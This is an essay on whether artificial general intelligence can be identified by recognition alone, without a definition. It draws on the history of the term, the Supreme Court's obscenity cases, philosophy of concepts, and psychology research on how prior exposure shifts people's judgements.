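# "I'll know it when I see it" as a definition of artificial general intelligence, and how exposure to AI changes the judgement

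## What is meant by "we will know AGI when we see it"

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do roughly the full range of intellectual tasks that people can do. The leading AI companies aim to build one. People disagree about exactly what would count as AGI, and a common reply is that nobody needs to settle the question because people will know AGI when they see it. This reply relies on the recognition standard, the rule that a system is AGI if observers who see it judge that it is, without any stated criterion.

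The objection to this rule is that what people recognise as AGI depends on the AI they have already seen. Someone who has used chatbots every day for three years will not react to a new one as a person from 2015 would have. If that is right, every new AI system changes the standard by which people judge later ones.

### Origin of the term and its main definitions

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 conference paper in which Mark Gubrud argued that new technologies could set off an arms race. Gubrud defined advanced artificial general intelligence as systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can reason with general knowledge, and could stand in for a human mind in almost any phase of industrial or military operations. He did not require the systems to be conscious. His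 examples of their uses were running a mine or a factory, piloting an aircraft and planning a battle.

Others arrived at the phrase independently. In about 2002 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel was editing a book with Cassio Pennachin on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that the working title was "Real AI", which he thought too controversial, so he asked friends for something better. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years afterwards. He was never quite happy with the name and objected to all three words. Among his objections were that no real intelligence is totally general and that nobody has a totally clear idea of what "intelligence" means.

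The word "general" in AGI marked a contrast with narrow systems, which do one kind of task well and cannot do most others. The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, quoted in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, says the term caught on among researchers who felt that such projects had lost sight of the field's original aim. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, remembers it as a put-down of everybody else's research. How many kinds of task a system can do is also separate from how well it does them. Musser points out in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026) that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word) were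 general but barely articulate. Anyone defining AGI has to decide how much range and how much skill to require.

People define AGI differently. The best-known definition is in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which uses the term for "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Goertzel's loose definition, quoted in the writer Jasmine Sun's essay *agi (disambiguation)*, requires a reasonable degree of self-understanding and the ability to learn to solve problems the system did not know about when it was built. Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, defines AGI as a system that "adapts at least as generally as a human scientist". *A Definition of AGI* defines it as one that matches the cognitive abilities of a well-educated adult.

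These wordings can lead to opposite conclusions about the same machine. Suppose a system did most office jobs better than the people who do them now, but could learn no new skills after its release. It might well pass OpenAI's test, but it would fail Goertzel's and Bennett's. Real systems have already caused similar disagreements. In 2023 Microsoft researchers reported "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4, an OpenAI language model. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), both sides in the dispute that followed largely agreed about what the model did, but disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence. Further testing of GPT-4 could not have settled that dispute. Also in 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued that AGI had already arrived, because language models could do things their makers had not directly trained them to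 do. Joscha Bach, another early advocate of AGI research, told Musser in 2026 that a truly intelligent system should not need to take in the whole internet first.

### The recognition standard in use

The idea that one can skip all this is not a straw man. When Sun asked a friend what AGI was, he shrugged the question off as semantic. "We'll know AGI when we see it," he said, and compared it to "that court case about obscenity". (He was thinking of US Supreme Court Justice Potter Stewart, who wrote of hard-core pornography that he knew it when he saw it.)

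The economist Tyler Cowen went further and applied the rule to an actual product, OpenAI's o3 model, released in April 2025. In a post on his blog Marginal Revolution, *o3 and AGI, is April 16th AGI day?* (2025), he wrote that he seriously thought o3 was AGI. He dismissed the test scores ("Benchmarks, benchmarks, blah blah blah") and wrote, "Maybe AGI is like porn — I know it when I see it." He added that he had now seen it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus did not think o3 was AGI, and his reply a day later, *OpenAI's o3 and Tyler Cowen's Misguided AGI Fantasy* (2025), described Cowen's argument as "half-assed".

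Executives talk in a similar way. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in a 2024 interview that he no longer thought of AGI as a moment in time, and that he and his interviewer would probably not agree on the month or even the year it arrived. In September 2026, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang spoke of AGI as having arrived. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) notes that neither of them gave a definition, a test or a threshold.

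Unlike her friend, Sun concluded that we *won't* know AGI when we see it. She expects that some company will declare AGI, people will argue online about whether it counts, and the world will look much the same as the day before. The exchange between Cowen and Marcus fits her forecast rather well, but it is limited evidence because it involves only two commentators, who have long held opposing opinions about AI.

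### Cannot, need not, not yet

People who decline to define AGI may mean quite different things by it, and the objection does not bear on all of them.

Some think that AGI cannot be defined. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level intelligence" has no fixed reference point, because humans differ enormously in ability, schooling and access to tools, and there is no agreed list of tasks or way of adding up the results. This shows that "human-level" is not a mathematical property, but not that the phrase is useless. People manage to use the word "tall" without a fixed comparison class, although who counts as tall depends on the comparison group. The psychologist Alison Gopnik goes further, saying, "There's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural." If she is right, the recognition standard is also doubtful, since observers who thought they were recognising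 AGI would be responding to something else, perhaps fluency or usefulness.

Cowen and Sun's friend make a different claim, that AGI *need not* be defined, and this is the recognition standard proper. It is easy to confuse with merely having no definition. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has said that he does not have a "one-sentence, pithy definition" of AGI, a remark that Hanna and Bender quote in *The Myth of AGI* (2025) as evidence of how vague the term is. That remark alone does not express the recognition standard, because someone can lack a definition and still think one is needed.

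A third group thinks that AGI has not been defined *yet*. In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, defended this view in *What is AGI?* He pointed out that people did useful work on numbers and self-driving cars before they had precise definitions of either. For the time being he leaned towards an "employment test", which a machine passes if it can do the jobs people ordinarily do, and he expected to pick a new working definition within twenty years. This is a reasonable approach for a young field, but whoever picks the later definition will have seen the systems built in the meantime.

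Another option is to drop the term as a goal. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* that the shared term creates an "illusion of consensus", and that the underlying disagreements are about values. If they are right, waiting will not produce the missing definition.

The objection from exposure is an objection to the claim that we need not define AGI. A person can accept it and still believe that a good definition is possible, in which case the objection is a reason to write the definition down soon.

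### The argument in steps

1. The recognition standard offers no criterion beyond the judgement of observers.
2. In making that judgement, observers compare the new system with a reference point, that is, with the set of cases they already know.
3. Prior exposure (observers' earlier contact with AI systems, by use or by report) moves the reference point.
4. A standard that moves with the thing it measures cannot be fixed beforehand.
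5. So the recognition standard cannot serve as a measure, or as a trigger set in advance.

A trigger is a condition in a contract or law that, when met, changes somebody's rights or duties. OpenAI's charter contains a voluntary commitment that works similarly. The company promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. The typical condition it suggests is a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Nobody can tell whether that condition is met without knowing what counts as success.

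Step 1 is only the claim that the rule gives observers nothing further to appeal to when they disagree. When Cowen and Marcus disagreed about o3, for example, all they could do under the rule was keep looking at it. Observers may still judge well, and they may be responding to real features of a system that they can't put into words.

Cowen's own advice suggests that the judgement is comparative. He told his readers to put lots of questions to o3 and then ask themselves, "just how much smarter was I expecting AGI to be?" Readers who do this compare o3 with their expectations, and people form expectations from what they have met before. An observer who can name an absolute feature to look for, such as the ability to learn a new trade, has a criterion and no longer needs the recognition standard, so pointing to such a feature would not defend the standard.

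The argument depends mostly on step 3, which is a factual claim about people. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says ChatGPT would have passed for an AGI* reports Altman as saying that systems like GPT-4 would have passed for AGI to "a lot of people" ten years earlier, whereas now people see "a nice little chatbot". Computer scientists call this the AI effect, the tendency to stop counting an ability as a sign of intelligence once a machine has it. Altman's remark supports step 3, but it is weak evidence because it is a guess about what people would have said, and his company gains if people believe they underrate its products. Experiments on judgement offer better evidence.

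The bar for AGI may also fall. Musser observes that the field used to redraw the boundary between humans and machines after each advance to keep the two distinct, but that the leading AI companies now try to remove the distinction. Sun finds that definitions of AGI have gradually moved over half a century towards what is measurable and achievable. Exposure to AI might make one observer harder to impress and persuade another that AGI has already arrived. The argument requires only that the bar shift far enough, in either direction, to change verdicts.

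Step 4 has a gap, because a moving standard could still be usable if we knew how far it moved. Surveyors used to measure land with steel tapes that lengthen in the heat, and they could correct for this because they knew by how much. The same might work for AGI if psychologists could say how far a year of using chatbots moves a person's idea of it. But the parties to an agreement would need that correction before anyone had encountered the systems that cause the shift.

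The conclusion also applies only to measures and triggers. Cowen could tell his readers what he thought of o3 without either. Parties who want a trigger could name a panel of judges and promise to abide by its vote. This would give them an operational definition, meaning one that specifies the procedure and the result that settle whether the term applies. But the panel members would keep using AI until they voted, and that exposure could change their judgement.

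The obvious alternative to relying on observers is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. The Science News article *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* (2025) likens benchmarks to student exams. The questions stay the same whatever the examiners have seen since writing them. But a benchmark score is a proxy for the ability researchers want to measure, and it can be a poor one. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues note that researchers still debate whether "language understanding" benchmarks measure language understanding at all. A model may also score well because the questions were in its training data. So even if the recognition standard fails, a benchmark is not necessarily the right replacement.

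The claim that exposure to AI has *polluted* people's judgement in step 3 needs evidence, because a judgement can also change by getting better. The history of chess as a proxy is a reason for this caution. In 1958 Allen Newell and colleagues wrote that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to "have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". In 1976 the mathematician I. J. Good still thought that a program of grandmaster strength would bring machine ultra-intelligence very close. Deep Blue later beat the world champion, but it could do nothing except play chess. Muehlhauser, who collected these quotations, says that in the 1960s he might have made the same mistake about self-driving cars, because he would not have foreseen that Google's engineers could get so far by mapping almost every road in the country beforehand.

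People who stopped treating chess as a sign of general intelligence after 1997 had learned something about chess. Newell and colleagues had allowed for this possibility when they noted that a device might be to human thought what the wheel is to the leg. The word "polluted" is a much better fit for someone who had always said that proving a major new theorem would show general intelligence, then dropped the idea the day a machine proved one, without learning anything about how it was done. This distinction is less helpful for a contract trigger, though. A contract signed in 1976 that left AGI to the judgement of observers would have meant one thing to Good then and another after Deep Blue, however sound his reasons for changing his mind.

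## Recognising something without being able to define it

Step 1 of the argument is that the recognition standard offers no criterion beyond the observer's judgement. That is true but not obviously a fault, since people recognise many things they can't define, and are usually right. A case with evidence on both sides can help test whether AGI is one of those things. Suppose a company builds a system that proves theorems mathematicians have failed to prove for decades, but can't run a small shop. Put in charge of a corner grocery, it orders far more lettuce than it can sell, gives anyone who asks a discount the shop can't afford, and bankrupts the business within months. Further instructions don't help. Is this system AGI?

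### Potter Stewart and the obscenity cases

The phrase "I know it when I see it" became famous through *Jacobellis v. Ohio* (1964), a U.S. Supreme Court case about a film. Ohio had convicted Nico Jacobellis, who ran a cinema there, for showing *The Lovers*, a French film with an explicit love scene. Six of the nine justices voted to overturn the conviction, but no more than two signed any one opinion. Potter Stewart, one of the six, thought the Court had been trying "to define what may be indefinable", and that the Constitution let governments punish only hard-core pornography. He declined to define that category and doubted that he ever could, but he wrote "I know it when I see it" and concluded that the film did not belong to it.

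People who borrow the phrase for AGI tend to forget that Stewart used it to say that a film was not hard-core pornography. It is often easy to recognise that something falls well short of a category, and nobody needs a definition to see that a thermostat is not AGI. Cowen used the phrase to make the harder judgement that o3 is AGI.

Chief Justice Earl Warren, who dissented, asked who could define "hard core pornography" any more clearly than "obscenity". He accepted that courts could work with loosely defined words, as they had for centuries with "negligence", which nobody had defined except in very general terms. But the Court was supposed to guide legislatures and lower courts, and he thought most of its recent obscenity decisions gave them no guidance.

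From 1967 the Supreme Court reversed obscenity convictions without explanation whenever at least five justices, each applying his own test, thought the material was not obscene. It decided 31 cases this way. These cases give some support to relying on recognition, since justices who could not agree on a rule still agreed on verdicts. But booksellers could not learn from those verdicts what they could legally sell.

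In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Miller v. California* (1973), five justices agreed on a test for the first time since 1957. Under this test, a work is obscene only if it meets three conditions:

- The average person, applying contemporary community standards, would find that the work as a whole appeals to a prurient interest in sex.
- It shows, in a patently offensive way, sexual conduct that state law specifically defines.
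- As a whole it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

Under the Court's test, jurors still had to recognise patently offensive material when they saw it, and they could apply their own community's standards instead of the nation's. But they could convict only over material showing kinds of conduct that the state had described beforehand, and appeal courts could review the result.

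Stewart voted against the new test, joining William Brennan's dissents in *Miller* and in a companion case, *Paris Adult Theatre I v. Slaton* (1973). In the *Paris* dissent, Brennan quoted Stewart's phrase to reject it as a basis for law. He wrote that the justices had assumed they knew obscenity when they saw it, but were "manifestly unable to describe it in advance". He added that the meaning of terms like "prurient interest" varies with "the experience, outlook, and even idiosyncrasies of the person defining them". Nobody could be certain something was obscene until five justices had said so, but the Constitution requires criminal laws to give people fair notice of what they forbid.

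Brennan's remark about experience closely resembles step 3 of the argument about AGI, although he offered it as common sense and cited no evidence. Stewart only joined the opinion and might have put some of it differently. Still, his position had changed a lot since 1964, when he was willing to let states punish a category he could not describe. He later complained that the phrase "I know it when I see it" might end up as his epitaph, according to Middle Tennessee State University's encyclopedia entry *Jacobellis v. Ohio*.

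The legal scholar Paul Gewirtz defended the phrase in a 1996 Yale Law Journal article, *On "I Know It When I See It"*, arguing that intuition and emotion have a proper place in judging. Wright (2006) quotes Gewirtz's observation that the phrase is shocking only because it appears in a Supreme Court opinion. Wright also warns against assuming that intuitions are nonrational, which seems right, since a chess master who sees a strong move at once may be drawing on thousands of earlier games. The legal scholar Oldfather describes a group of judges who believe that a concept may properly count as law even if nobody can put it into words.

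This is a good defence of a judge who has to decide the case in front of him, but it helps a bookseller much less, because he has to know whether his stock is legal before any judge has looked at it. People who want to attach consequences to AGI in advance have the same problem.

A shifting standard might also suit obscenity better than AGI. Brennan's opinion in *Jacobellis* quotes Judge Learned Hand, who wrote in 1913 that it was no objection if the word "obscene" had "a varying meaning from time to time". Hand wanted the word to follow the public's changing sense of decency. That is reasonable if the law exists to stop people from shocking the public, because what shocks the public changes. But AGI is meant to be a fact about the machine, and the prover could amaze people this year and bore them in ten years without having changed.

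### The case for recognition

Outside the courts, people reliably recognise many things without being able to state a rule for them. Most people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd, but couldn't describe it well enough for a stranger to find it. An experienced birdwatcher may identify a bird by the way it flies, before she can see the markings listed in a field guide. English speakers can hear that "the big red bus" is fine and "the red big bus" is odd, but few could state the rule for adjective order. If the birdwatcher couldn't define a sparrowhawk, that would be no reason to doubt her when she identified one.

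The demand for a definition often rests on the idea that all the things we call by one name must have something in common. Ludwig Wittgenstein argued against this idea in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), using the example of games. Chess has a winner and tennis takes skill, but a child's game of throwing a ball against a wall has no winner, and some card games are pure luck. Wittgenstein told his readers to look at the games instead of assuming they had a common feature. He said they would find overlapping similarities, like those of build, eyes and walk among members of a family, and he called this family resemblance. Intelligence may well work the same way, so that a good nurse and a good chess player can both be intelligent without sharing any single feature that makes them so.

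So the lack of a definition does not show that "AGI" is meaningless. But resemblances are easy to find. The prover resembles a great mathematician in one way and a pocket calculator in another, and Wittgenstein gives no way to decide how much resemblance is enough.

Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam offered a different account in the 1970s, for words like "gold" and "water". They held that "gold" refers to whatever has the same underlying nature as the samples people used to fix the word's meaning, even if those people did not know what that nature was. Chemists eventually discovered that what makes something gold is its atomic number, 79. Iron pyrites had therefore never been gold, even in a market where every buyer took it for gold. If this is right, a word can have a definite meaning long before anyone can define it, and people who apply it by eye can make mistakes that others later discover.

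This model gives defenders of the recognition standard strong support. Under it, "general intelligence" means whatever in human beings lets them do so many different things, and scientists will eventually find out which machines have it.

One difficulty is that samples do not always share a single nature. Putnam himself mentioned jade, which turned out to be two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. The most obvious candidate for a single nature behind human intelligence is *g*, a factor that psychologists infer because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) reviews criticisms of *g*, including that the pattern of scores is consistent with a common cause but also with other causal structures.

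Even if *g* were as real as atomic number, it would be an awkward criterion for AGI. If a machine did everything people can do by a completely different mechanism, few people would refuse to call it AGI, though they would refuse to call a perfect imitation of gold "gold". This suggests that people do not use "AGI" as they use "gold". Researchers at Google DeepMind likewise defined their levels of AGI by what a system can accomplish and deliberately left out its inner processes.

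Shapiro and Roberts (2019) add in *Open Texture and Analyticity* that people also sort things for purposes other than scientific ones. Cooks group tomatoes with lettuce, while biologists group them with oranges. A mathematics department and a grocery chain would likewise have different reasons for sorting machines, so they might classify the prover differently without either being wrong.

### What recognition needs

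The birdwatcher has several advantages. She has seen many birds before, and other birdwatchers mostly agree with her. When they don't, somebody can catch the bird and compare it with a museum specimen or test its DNA.

People who hope to recognise AGI have no earlier examples that everyone accepts, only humans to compare it with. Sun reports on jasmi.news that Shane Legg, the DeepMind co-founder who suggested the term, said in 2023 that humans were the most natural "reference machine". But one species is a very small sample, and possibly an odd one. Sun also quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun as saying that "Even human intelligence is very specialized." Someone who had only ever seen robins would not know whether a bird has to be small or able to fly, so they could not tell whether a penguin was a bird. People who judge AGI by the human sample similarly have to decide which human features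 matter.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues collect some of the features people have picked as signs of AGI. Mustafa Suleyman, another co-founder of DeepMind, proposed a test in which a system must turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. A system that bankrupts a grocery would almost certainly fail. The employment test that Muehlhauser leaned towards came from the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson. The prover would do badly on it, since it could do part of a mathematician's job and perhaps little else. Steve Wozniak, who co-founded Apple, wanted a machine to walk into an average American home and make coffee, which the prover cannot attempt without a body. Other people look for consciousness, which can't be determined from the proofs or the shop's accounts.

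Yet someone who regards mathematics as the highest form of human thought could say that the prover had passed the only test that matters. The opposite view is not obviously right either. Many people would be bad at running a shop, and hardly anyone can prove an important new theorem, but we do not doubt that they have general intelligence. We assume that they could learn to do other things, which is already a criterion for general intelligence.

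Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that choices like these always involve values. They call intelligence a "thick" concept, meaning that it both describes and evaluates, as "health" does. Two people could agree on all the facts about the prover, from its proofs to the crates of lettuce, and still disagree about whether it was AGI, because one valued mathematics and the other valued being able to cope.

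The birdwatcher also has agreement among judges. In some subjects, being correct means little more than having that agreement. If a sentence sounds fine to every English speaker, it is fine, and no laboratory could prove them wrong. Defining AGI as whatever competent observers agree is AGI would leave no answer when they disagree, as they surely would about the prover. They could vote, as the justices did, but a vote would not show that they had recognised the same thing. Even a unanimous judgement might only reflect their use of the same chatbots, since experiments show that what people have recently seen can change what they count as an instance of a category.

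Finally, there has to be some way to discover mistakes. Observers of AI can discover that they were wrong about what a system does. If it came out that the prover had copied its proofs from an unpublished manuscript, most people who had called it AGI would take it back. It is much harder to see how observers who were right about what a system does could discover that they were wrong to call it AGI. If somebody says the shop's failure proves that calling the system AGI was wrong, then running a shop, or whatever skill lies behind it, must have been part of the criterion all along.

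### Meno's question

Plato raised a similar puzzle in the *Meno*, where Socrates and Meno try to work out what virtue is. When Socrates admits that he does not know, Meno asks how Socrates will look for something if he has no idea what it is, and how he will recognise it if he comes across it (80d).

Socrates answers that the soul knew these things before birth and that learning is a kind of remembering. To demonstrate this, he asks an enslaved boy who has never studied geometry how to draw a square with twice the area of a given one. The boy first doubles the length of the side, and sees that this makes the area four times as big. He then tries one and a half times the length, which is still too big. With Socrates's help, he finds the right answer, a square drawn on the diagonal. Few philosophers today believe that learning is remembering, but the example is still instructive because it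 shows that the boy could give up his wrong answers by counting the squares.

A more common reply today is that a person can look for something while knowing only some things about it. A detective does not know who the murderer is, but she knows it is whoever stabbed the victim, which is enough to recognise the right person when she has the evidence. Socrates makes a related point later in the dialogue, that a man with a true opinion about the road to Larissa will get there as well as a man who knows the way.

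This reply does help with AGI, up to a point. "Able to do roughly what people can do" is a partial description that clearly excludes a thermostat and clearly includes a machine that proved the theorems, made a profit on the groceries and then trained as a nurse. Perhaps nearly everyone would recognise that machine as AGI. But the description doesn't settle whether the machine that only proved theorems counts, and neither does the recognition standard. The detective would have a similar problem if two people had carried out the stabbing together. This may not matter much to someone who only wants to know eventually whether AGI has arrived. It matters more for a commitment like OpenAI's, which the company means to act on before anyone has finished building AGI.

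### Open texture and essentially contested concepts

In 1945 the philosopher Friedrich Waismann gave a reason not to expect too much from writing the missing definition. Most of our concepts, he thought, have what he called open texture. As Shapiro and Roberts explain it, a word has open texture if there could be an object for which neither the way people have used the word so far nor the facts about the object determine whether the word applies. Waismann imagined going next door to check that there was a cat there, and finding a creature that looked and purred like a cat but later grew to a gigantic size, or came back to life after dying. Nobody had ever needed to decide whether such a creature would be a cat with extraordinary properties or a new species.

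Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. "Tall" is vague, but we can fix that by agreeing to call a man tall if he is at least 1.835 metres in height. We can't fix open texture this way, because we don't know beforehand where the gaps are. Waismann said that even "gold" had gaps, since someone might find a substance that passed every chemical test for gold but gave off a new kind of radiation. Followers of Kripke and Putnam would reply that scientists could then find out whether it was gold. Ben-Yami (2025) criticises Waismann for failing to separate questions about meaning from questions about what we can know, and the gold example does seem open to that criticism. The prover example is not, because we have supposed that we know all the facts about the prover and the question is still open.

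The philosopher Simon Blackburn's example of open texture, the word "mother", is a closer match. The woman who produced the egg used to be the woman who carried the child, and she usually brought it up as well. Once medicine made it possible to separate these roles, the question of which woman was the "real" mother no longer had a right answer. The word "intelligent" has a similar history. A person who can prove new theorems can generally learn how much lettuce to order, so people have had little reason to decide which of these abilities the word depends on. The prover can prove new theorems but can't learn how much lettuce to order.

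Open texture alone would be fairly easy to deal with. Shapiro and Roberts say that speakers who meet an unforeseen case can decide whether the word applies, let it take on two meanings, or coin new words, such as "gestational mother". Some gaps will remain, but people can make a term precise enough for their purpose. We should therefore expect to revise a definition of AGI, but open texture doesn't justify doing without one.

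People have already coined alternatives to "AGI". Holden Karnofsky, who used to run a large philanthropic fund, writes about "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, prefers "powerful AI", and Suleyman uses "artificial capable intelligence". Academics use "human-level machine intelligence". Sun, who lists most of these terms on jasmi.news, finds that most insiders still prefer "AGI".

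Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, offers an explanation of disputes like this. People argue endlessly over words such as "art" and "democracy", with respectable arguments, even after someone has pointed out that they use the word differently. Gallie imagined a championship in a game like skittles, with no points or referees. Each team has its own style of bowling, such as relying on speed, accuracy or spin, and the title goes to whichever team plays *best*. Each team's supporters call their own side the champions, and they are arguing about what good play is as much as about who has achieved it.

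Gallie says that a concept of this kind must stand for a valued achievement. The achievement must have several parts, which people can reasonably rank in different orders, and it must be open to unpredictable change. People who use the word must also know that others dispute their use of it. "AGI" meets all of these conditions. AI companies want their products to earn the label. It covers many abilities, which the prover's admirers and critics rank differently. New systems keep showing unexpected combinations of strengths and weaknesses. Anyone who calls a system AGI knows that others will object.

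Gallie anticipated the objection that such people are merely confused and are using one word for two different things. He answered that the teams are really competing for the same title if they all derive their styles from the same exemplar, an earlier team whose play they all accept as the way to play the game. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* applies Gallie's account to AGI and finds that it partly fits, but leaves open whether the parties to the dispute share an exemplar.

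The human being is the obvious candidate for the exemplar, since most people in the debate accept that humans have general intelligence and differ over which parts of it count. But Gopnik denies that humans have general intelligence at all. Evnine (2014), in *Essentially Contested Concepts and Semantic Externalism*, instead takes the exemplar to be one stage of a historical tradition, and the disputes to be about who is its rightful heir. This describes the researchers who adopted the term "AGI" fairly well, because they thought that builders of narrow systems had abandoned the field's original aim. Gallie's thesis is itself rather obscure, however, and Pennanen (2021), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, traces the conflicting interpretations of it partly to that obscurity.

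Gallie's account fits AGI better than Waismann's. Waismann's explains why our use of the word "intelligent" does not settle whether the prover is intelligent, but Gallie's also explains why people who know this keep arguing, and why new terms have not satisfied them. The fit is imperfect, because a machine that did everything people can do might well end most of the argument about AGI, whereas no painting could end the argument about what art is. The dispute may last only as long as machines are very good at some things and very bad at others.

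Anyone who needs an answer before then must choose one for a particular purpose. Gallie's account does not rule this out. A league can award a cup on points while supporters keep arguing about which team played best. Similarly, a grocer considering buying the prover can decide that only the shop counts.

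## How past experience shifts judgement

Justice Brennan wrote in 1973 that what people find obscene depends partly on their experience, but he cited no evidence for this. Psychologists have a good deal of evidence that experience affects judgement. Since the 1940s they have studied how people judge things such as lifted weights, sweet drinks, wages and coloured dots against others they have encountered. The results bear on step 2 of the argument about AGI, that observers compare a new system with cases they already know, and on the general part of step 3, that meeting further cases changes the comparison. The participants were not judging AI, so the results support the argument only as far as AGI resembles the things they did judge.

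### Adaptation level and range-frequency theory

The American psychologist Harry Helson made the reference point for a judgement something that could be calculated. The same weight can feel heavy after a run of light ones and light after a run of heavy ones. Helson called the point at which it feels neither heavy nor light the adaptation level. In his theory, this level is a weighted average of the things being judged, their background, and what the person retains from earlier experience. People judge a thing by how far it lies above or below that level, and each new experience moves the level towards it.

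Suppose a single number could measure an AI system's ability. No such number exists, and the scores here are invented. One observer has met five systems, which score 10, 15, 20, 25 and 60. Another has met systems that score 10, 60, 70, 80 and 90. Helson calculated the adaptation level, or neutral point, as a geometric mean, which for five numbers is the fifth root of their product. If all five systems count equally, the first observer's adaptation level is about 21, and the system with a score of 60 scores nearly three times that. The second observer's level is about 50, so the same system is only a little better than neutral.

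In *Context Effects in the Judgment of Visual Relative-Frequency*, people judged a given proportion to be higher when most of the others they saw were low, as Helson's theory predicts. But their judgements also changed with how spread out the proportions were, which an average alone can't explain.

In 1965 Allen Parducci, another American psychologist, published a theory that takes the spread into account. According to his range-frequency theory, people place a thing between the lowest and highest cases they know, and they also rank it among all those cases. Their judgement is a compromise between the two:

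judgement = w × (position in the range) + (1 − w) × (rank among known cases)

The position in the range is the distance of the thing being judged from the lowest case, divided by the distance between the lowest and highest cases. The rank is the share of the other cases that lie below it. Both run from 0 to 1, as does the weight w, and a larger w means that the range matters more. The table applies the formula to the system scoring 60, with w = 0.5.

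| Known cases (invented scores) | Position in the range | Rank | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 15, 20, 25, **60** | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10, **60**, 70, 80, 90 | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| 10, 15, 20, 25, **60**, and a person at 100 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| 10, **60**, 70, 80, 90, and a person at 100 | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.38 |

In the first two rows the system falls from the top of the scale to slightly below the middle. The system has not changed.

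Exposure to AI can still lower the judgement when observers compare machines with people, whose abilities stay much the same. The last two rows add a person who scores 100. Both observers now have the same lowest and highest cases, so the machine's position in the range no longer depends on which other machines they have met. Its rank still does, and the judgement drops from 0.68 to 0.38. Comparing machines with people would keep the judgement steady only for an observer who ignored rank.

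In this theory, exposure can make people easier or harder to impress, depending on which systems they have used. If the observer in the second row had also used five bad chatbots scoring 20 each, her judgement of the system would rise from 0.44 to 0.65.

The theory has done well beyond the laboratory examples it started from. *Being paid relatively well most of the time* lists supporting studies of how people judge wages, tips, personalities and the sweetness of drinks. *Do Student Evaluations of University Reflect Inaccurate Beliefs or Actual Experience?* applies it to students' satisfaction with, for example, how long they wait for comments on their work. The number of days is a fact, but students can judge whether the wait is acceptable only by comparing it with other waits.

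Such ratings may reflect how people use the rating scale rather than how much they value what they rate. *A Preregistered Falsification Test of the Decision by Sampling Model*, which concerns a related theory based on rank, notes that earlier researchers had explained similar results this way. Someone who used to give a wage six out of seven, and now gives it four, may value it as much as ever and be leaving room at the top for better wages. This matters less for AGI than for a psychologist studying how people value money, because the recognition standard depends on the verdict observers give. The standard has still moved if they find a system as impressive as they ever would have but now save the word "AGI" for something better.

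### Blue dots, threatening faces and research proposals

Calling a system AGI is a yes-or-no judgement. The best-known experiments on how such judgements shift are in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, *Science*, 2018), which reports seven studies of Harvard students. In Study 1, each student looked at 1,000 dots, one at a time, for half a second each. The dots ranged from very purple to very blue, and the student pressed one key for "blue" and another for "not blue". The students were not told whether their answers were right.

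About half of the first 200 dots came from the blue half of the spectrum. One group kept seeing this mixture to the end. For the other group, the experimenters cut the share of blue dots in steps, until it reached 6% from the 351st dot onwards. They analysed the answers of 21 people. The group with the steady mixture judged the last 200 dots as it had judged the first 200. The other group began to call dots blue that it would earlier have called not blue. Levari and colleagues named this prevalence-induced concept change, meaning a shift in what people count as an instance of a concept when instances become rarer or more common.

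The researchers then tried to prevent the shift. In Study 2, with 39 people, they told students that blue dots would become less common. In Study 3, with 91, they asked some students to give the same answer if they saw the same dot again, and gave others the same instruction plus a $10 bonus if they were among the five most consistent. The shift appeared in every group whose blue dots became rare. It was smallest among the students offered the bonus, but larger among those given only the instruction than among those given no instruction. In Study 4, with 37 people, it made no significant difference whether the blue dots became rare gradually or all at once.

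Two further studies extended the result beyond colour. In Study 6, 48 students judged whether the people in 800 computer-generated faces were threats. When threatening faces became rare, the students began to see threats in faces they would earlier have judged harmless. In Study 7, 84 students played members of an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short research proposals. As clearly unethical proposals fell from a third of the total to about 4%, the students rejected more of the ambiguous ones. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant, tell them that it relieved itching, and record their reaction when it caused itching.

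In all of these studies the thing people were looking for became rarer, whereas capable AI systems have become more common. Study 5 is therefore the most relevant. In its experimental group, the share of blue dots rose from 6% to 50%, and by the end the students were calling dots "not blue" that they had earlier called blue. If capable AI systems are like the blue dots, people who meet more of them should become stricter about what counts as intelligent. This is consistent with the AI effect and with Altman's guess that GPT-4 would have passed for AGI ten years earlier.

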